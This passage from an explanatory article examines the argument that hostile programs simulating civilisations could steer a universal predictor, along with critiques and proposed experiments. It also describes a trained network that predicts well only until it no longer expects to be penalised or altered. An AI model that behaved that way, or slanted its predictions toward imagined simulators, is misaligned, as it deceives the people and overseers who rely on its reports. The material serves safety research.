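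Meulemans and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to train sequence models to approximate Bayesian prediction robustly from a prior that favours simple universes, or how to preserve that ability through continual learning. The ideal agent updates exactly on one unbroken history, while developers train networks by gradient descent on batches of separate episodes. A network that fits recent data too closely may fail when other agents learn and change their behaviour.

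They also expect any practical network to leave the true universe out of its mixture, and they don't know whether the benefits would then fade gradually or disappear. Their convergence proofs cover agents that plan ahead in specific ways, not the written reasoning of language models. Their agents predict one another consistently only because they all use the same idealised predictor, which separately trained networks would not share.

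## The argument that hostile programs could steer a universal predictor

The universal mixture contains programs that match the data for a long time and then stop matching them. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that some of these programs would go wrong at exactly the moments that matter most. They simulate worlds whose inhabitants want to influence anyone who relies on the mixture, and the inhabitants choose the moment. Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains the argument in detail. It rests on five premises:

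1. Some short programs simulate whole worlds in which intelligent agents evolve.
2. Some of these agents realise that their world's program has weight in a prior that people elsewhere use to make decisions, and they want to influence those decisions.
3. The agents can control whatever part of their world the program prints, so they can make its output match the data that those people observe.
4. They keep the output accurate until an important decision depends on the next prediction, and then make it misleading.
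5. Together, such hostile programs have at least about as much weight as the honest program, which simulates the process that actually produces the data.

If all five premises hold, the agents strongly influence what the mixture predicts about the decision. The forum index *Malign Prior Arguments* tracks the debate, which has taken place mostly in blog posts and comments. Nobody appears to have tested the argument in an experiment.

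### Why a short program might contain a civilisation

Xu illustrates the idea with an imaginary version of Python in which programmers must type every character outside quotation marks ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and call a command that runs quoted text. If the language had a safety feature that Python lacks, almost none of its shortest programs would benefit. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts what a person will type next may simulate a simpler universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, rather than simulating that person directly.

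Solomonoff's prior allows this because it penalises programs only for their length. A program can simulate billions of years of evolution before it prints anything without losing any weight.

Xu estimates the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The rules take about six bytes in a very compact language, a starting pattern of eight by eight cells takes another eight, and two more specify which cell to print and how often. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though Xu allows for anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes. Describing the situation of someone who is using the prior for an important decision takes perhaps a million bytes, so a hostile program could be much longer than Xu estimates and still be shorter than that description.

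The eight bytes for the starting pattern are a guess. Some known patterns of this size grow forever, and in a variant of the game one copies itself, but nobody has shown that any of them leads to intelligent life. The 16 bytes also specify only a world with agents in it, and those agents still have to print one particular person's data. If they pick at random among a billion possible targets, each target gets a billionth of the program's weight, which is the same as adding 30 bits to the program's length.

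Christiano answers that the agents can ignore targets that offer them nothing. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a reference machine on which the agents' own world has a short program, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those cases makes each remaining target between $10^9$ and $10^{12}$ times as likely, a gain of 30 to 40 bits. The honest program doesn't get this gain, because it has to pick out one camera from all the places in its universe, most of which nobody uses to decide anything. People could reduce the agents' advantage by choosing their reference machine according to obscure historical details, because agents elsewhere would then struggle to tell which version of the prior to aim at.

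### What the regret bound still guarantees

Suppose a hostile program and the honest program have both printed the right data so far. Bayes' rule then leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged. If no other programs matter, the mixture gives the hostile program's false prediction a probability of 99.9% when that program is ten bits shorter than the honest one, and 0.1% when it is ten bits longer. The prediction therefore depends on a small difference in length between two very long programs, and nobody can compute that difference.

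Once the true outcome is observed, the hostile program loses all its weight, and a mixture that was badly misled has lost about ten bits. The regret bound limits how often this can happen. If the honest program is 1,000 bits long, the mixture's total loss on the data is at most 1,000 bits. However many hostile programs there are, the mixture can therefore make at most 100 errors of that size, and with enough data the programs lose their influence.

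That is a real limit, but it helps little if one wrong prediction leads to an irreversible decision. The bound also doesn't cover predictions that nobody checks. A comment on Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) raises the case of options that people are unlikely to choose. If the mixture falsely predicts that a plan would fail, people may drop the plan, and no later observation contradicts the prediction. The hostile program then keeps its weight, just as an agent with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior keeps its false beliefs about actions it never takes.

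Xu argues that a program needs no extra instruction to turn misleading, so it need not be longer than one that stays accurate. The agents decide to switch, for the same reasons that first led them to predict accurately. This argument works as long as such agents arise from simple rules. If a programmer had to write in their aims by hand, the program would be longer.

### Can the agents know what to print?

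The premise that agents control the output has drawn the most detailed criticism. A Turing machine here has work tapes and a separate output tape that it can write to but not read. The agents live on the work tapes, where they can find no information about how the machine prints. One critic imagines a machine with 80 instructions, each of which might print a 0, print a 1 or print nothing, regardless of what happens in the simulated world. That makes $3^{80}$ possible printing rules. If all are equally likely, agents who bet on one of them have about a 1 in $2^{127}$ chance of being right. Specifying the correct rule therefore takes about 127 bits, almost as many as specifying Xu's entire civilisation. The critic adds that sensible agents would not devote many resources to such a bet, especially if they thought that misleading output would make somebody switch their world off.

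Xu's exposition contains most of a reply to this objection. Agents need not rely on a single printing rule, because they can place the same message in many parts of their world and favour the parts that are easiest to describe. In the Game of Life, for example, a cell near the starting pattern takes fewer bits to specify than a distant one, and printing a cell's state takes fewer bits than printing its opposite. The honest program faces the same difficulty, since hardly any printing rules follow the recordings of one particular camera. It must also specify when to start printing, so agents that arrive late need not be at a disadvantage. The reply is right that only the comparison between the agents and the honest program matters. But this makes the objection less clear, because neither side has a way to estimate the ratio between two such tiny probabilities.

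Another critic doubts that the agents could work out whom to influence. They live in a computable world, so they can neither compute the universal prior nor simulate anyone who does. They can only simulate people who use a computable stand-in. If the stand-in includes the agents' own program, then simulating its users means simulating themselves, with a delay that grows at every level, so they can never look ahead to their own next output. The critic also argues that anyone who builds a stand-in for practical use will penalise slow programs. A program that has to evolve a civilisation before it produces any output would then have almost no weight, too little for the agents to influence the predictions.

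Defenders answer that rough knowledge is enough. An expert on an advisory panel can guess how a government will weigh the panel's opinions without building a copy of the government. Agents can likewise reason about a process without running it, so this answer handles the problem of self-simulation reasonably well. But it doesn't address the penalty on slow programs, which reduces their weight regardless of what the agents know. That penalty seems the more serious problem for any predictor that could actually be run.

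Xu thinks agents with opposite aims would not cancel one another out, because a program's weight falls exponentially with its length, and the simplest world may outweigh all the others that care about a given decision. Even a hundred equally simple civilisations could each act with a probability of 1%, so each would have some chance of getting its way.

### Wyeth's change of mind

Wyeth used to reject the argument for a different reason. If Solomonoff induction assigns a high probability to our living in a simulation that somebody will tamper with, that probability may be correct, in which case nobody is attacking the predictor.

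Wyeth changed position after noticing that Solomonoff induction doesn't assume something people know, which is that whatever makes predictions about the universe is part of it and runs on some physical device. Hypotheses on which the data come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust therefore receive no special penalty, and the honest program needs bits to single out a robot's sensors. A program that simulates a civilisation interested only in decision makers can leave out most of those bits. This gives simulators an advantage in the mixture that they would not have in a human's reasoning.

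Wyeth quotes a comparison by Wei Dai in which the simulators live in a universe with the same laws of physics as ours and run a trillion copies of our planet. Each program then consists of the shared laws, some starting conditions and a pointer to the place where the data are read. If each copy is as easy to point to as the original planet, the copies together have a trillion times its weight. But the weights of all the pointers within one universe add up to at most one, so a pointer to one of a trillion copies must take about 40 bits on average. Running more copies helps the simulators only if it increases the share of all possible pointers that lead to a copy.

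Several of Wyeth's doubts remain. The hostile program also has to specify when the intervention comes. Moments with short descriptions become rarer as time passes, so if no intervention occurs, the predictor should slowly come to assign a low probability to one, though this may take many years. The simulators' world must have simple laws, evolve life fairly early (a late date takes more bits to specify), and have a great deal of computing power to spare for other universes. Its inhabitants must also care what happens in those universes, and Wyeth suspects that caring about this is a philosophical mistake. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

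### A version without Solomonoff's prior

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, claims that the argument does not depend on Solomonoff induction. The paper's example is an oracle, a very capable AI that always reports the most likely observable outcome. Its users ask whether their president will, in ten years, approve of having gone to war with some aliens, or of having surrendered to them. On ordinary evidence, war is the better choice. But the oracle reasons that simulating an oracle at such a moment takes few resources, so there may be millions of simulated oracles for each real one. Whoever runs the simulations can decide what the simulated oracles observe afterwards. If most civilisations that would run them have values closer to the aliens', the simulated president will approve of surrender. The oracle therefore predicts approval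 for surrender, and its users surrender.

Matolcsi traces the failure to two differences between the oracle and its users. First, simulators who want to influence an oracle don't need to simulate a farmer on the border in detail, so the farmer has much less reason than the oracle to suspect being in a simulation. Second, the users asked for a probability when they needed an expected value. A decision in the real world may shape a large part of the universe, while one in a brief simulation affects almost nothing, so the real case should get far more weight than its probability alone would give it. In Matolcsi's account, Solomonoff's prior is only one way of weighing the infinitely many situations that match an observer's data.

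Matolcsi's simpler version of the argument reaches the same conclusion as Christiano's without the calculations about program length, which makes it harder to check. For a predictor to be vulnerable, Christiano's version requires a mixture that contains the hostile programs, while Matolcsi's requires only a reasoner that can think of them. A trained network could be capable of that without containing such a mixture.

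### Hostile programs in a training set

The truncated universal prior that Grau-Moya and colleagues used as a training distribution gives hostile programs of Christiano's kind a weight of exactly zero, because its programs stop before they could simulate a civilisation. Each program has 200 memory cells and 1,000 steps. A Game of Life grid of 14 by 14 cells would just fit in that memory, but updating it once means checking eight neighbours for each of 196 cells, or 1,568 checks, so the program would probably run out of steps before it finished the first update. If a program that could eventually evolve agents prints something within the limit, the sampler includes that output, but no agents have evolved by then.

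Raising the limit would eventually bring these programs back, but nobody knows how high it would have to be. Even then, their low weight would keep them out of any real training set. Xu's 128-bit program would have about one chance in $5\times10^{30}$ of appearing among the 64 million sequences used in those experiments. A source with a weight of $2^{-300}$, or 37 bytes, is well within Xu's range and would have a chance of about $3\times10^{-83}$.

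Training does little to make a network learn a rare source such as this one. If the network treated 1,000 of the source's bits as coin tosses, its average loss would rise by less than $10^{-87}$ bits, which is too little for any computer to detect during training.

Internet text may include passages that people planted to mislead a model. This is a different threat from hostile programs, because it works through data that developers can inspect.

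### What low loss leaves open

The same arithmetic applies to the honest program. In Christiano's argument both programs are long, so both have minute weights, and the exact mixture's prediction depends on the ratio between them. A network trained on samples gets no data from either program, so it cannot learn this ratio. Its prediction after the history that the two programs share depends on how it generalises from other sequences.

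Low training loss cannot show that this generalisation is safe, because the $\eta/w$ bound places no useful limit on errors for a source of weight $2^{-300}$. Li and Teng built a predictor that guesses at random after a rare opening, but it could have been built to be confidently wrong there instead. If the mixture gives the opening a probability of $2^{-300}$, the predictor could give the true next bit a probability of one in a million, for 1,000 bits in a row, and its approximation gap would grow by less than $10^{-86}$ bits.

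Training to imitate a mixture therefore breaks the link between a program's shortness and its influence on predictions, which Christiano's argument relies on. This doesn't show that networks are safe from hostile steering. The simplicity bias measured in untrained networks might favour the honest continuation, but researchers measured it on functions of seven bits. Networks also have no calculation that corresponds to comparing the lengths of two programs.

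### Could a network reach the same hypotheses by reasoning?

A capable network might form hypotheses about simulators even if its training data never mentioned them. A reviewer whose comments were published with Xu's post argues that the problem needs only three things: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that describe the predictor's own observations instead of the world as a whole, and enough reasoning power to estimate what kinds of civilisation exist. The reviewer expects any powerful agent to prefer simple explanations, and so thinks the problem may extend to neural networks and to priors that penalise slow programs.

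The 1,000-step limit on training programs would not prevent this, because a network can reason about a civilisation without simulating it, as Xu and Matolcsi do. Grau-Moya and colleagues also note that writing out intermediate steps lets a network carry out longer computations than a single pass allows. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers a predictor that assigns a high probability to its training data having come from a simulation. Whoever ran the simulation could then obtain almost any prediction by changing what happens in it. Describing a safe situation in the prompt and asking what follows may not prevent this, because anything developers describe could also happen inside a simulation.

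*Notes on Learning the Prior* describes a related danger that involves no simulated worlds. Training might produce a network that pursues a simple goal of its own and predicts well only as a means to that goal. It could stop predicting well once it no longer expected to be penalised or altered. Such a network might have no higher training loss than one without such a goal, so whether this happens depends on which kind of network training tends to find.

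Critics reply that the argument does not apply to deep learning. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a circuit whose size and running time are fixed in advance, rather than going through programs of different lengths and weighting them. People who take the argument seriously often restate the theory for algorithms of a fixed size, but nobody has shown that hostile algorithms take up a large share of the possible weight settings, as the restated argument requires. Even the weaker claim that a uniform prior over weights resembles a prior over programs has not been proved, as Bushnaq acknowledges.

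Limiting programs' running time does not settle the matter either. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one participant notes that a time limit would usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis, since simulating it takes far too long. The remaining programs might include efficient predictors with priors, and perhaps goals, of their own. Another participant answers that the error bound covers these too, and that a predictor running inside another program is rarely the shortest way to make its predictions. Xu reports a similar worry from Evan Hubinger, who studies deceptive behaviour in trained networks. The fastest way to solve a task may be to search for a network and then run it, and requiring that network to be fast might increase the total time. A speed limit on the whole program can then still allow slow, unwanted computation in the network it finds.

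The critics have the stronger case against the original argument, because its calculations concern a prior that gradient descent does not use. They have less to say about a network that reasons its way to the idea of simulators. Ordinary training gives some protection in that case. No simulator intervenes during training, so a network that shifted its predictions towards what simulators might want would do worse whenever the shift mattered. But this protection covers only situations that resemble the training data, and very important decisions may not resemble it.

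Evidence from people is mildly reassuring. Matolcsi thinks it quite likely that the post was written inside a short simulation, yet would refuse to bet on seeing a supernatural sign afterwards, because winning money matters only if the world goes on. A network trained on human writing might learn to treat the idea the same way. However, Matolcsi's reason applies to decisions, so it would not stop an oracle whose only task is to report probabilities from reporting that a simulation is likely.

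### Which premises an experiment could test

Most of the premises about other worlds cannot be tested. Researchers could search small programs for patterns that copy themselves, which would give some evidence of how short a program can be and still produce life-like processes. The search would not show what a civilisation would want, or whether it would try to influence a prior.

The premise that accurate programs later change course has a harmless counterpart in programs that print a regular pattern for a long time and then do something else. One could count these programs using the program-generating code that Grau-Moya and colleagues released, and check whether their share grows as the step limit rises. No agents would be involved, but the count would show how much weight a prior of this type gives to late changes.

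The comparison between hostile and honest weights is the easiest part to test, because an experimenter can set the weights. Take a mixture with an exact solution and add two sources. Both print the same irregular opening of 60 bits and then zeros. One prints zeros forever, while the other switches to ones at position 100 and has nine times the weight. Chance alone would produce the opening with a probability of only $2^{-60}$, so after the opening the exact mixture is almost certain that one of the two sources is at work. It gives a 1 at position 100 a probability of about 0.9, whether the two sources are common or rare. For 64 million training sequences, the design looks like this:

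| Combined weight of the two sources | Expected training sequences from them | Exact probability of the switch |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{-10}$ | 62,500 | 0.9 |
| $2^{-20}$ | 61 | 0.9 |
| $2^{-30}$ | 0.06 | 0.9 |

A network should learn the switch in the top row. In the bottom row, it has almost certainly never seen either source. If it has learned from other sequences that long runs of zeros continue, it will give the switch a probability near zero, and approximation would then have removed the failure. The middle row would show how many examples a network needs to learn a rare source that switches. A harder test would be to train the network on many sources that switch at easily described positions, such as powers of two, leave out one such position, and check whether the network still expects a switch there. That would come closer to Christiano's worry, because the network would have to form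 a hypothesis that its training data never contained.

Researchers could test Matolcsi's version of the argument on language models that reason in writing. They could ask a model to forecast events whose outcomes they know but the model does not, and vary only how much they tell it depends on the answer. They could also add the simulation argument to some of the prompts. If the model's probabilities changed with the stated stakes, and its written reasoning mentioned simulators, that would be the first evidence that the argument can affect a trained predictor. A null result would be weaker evidence, because a model might ignore the argument in a test but act on it when the decision was real or when the model was more capable.
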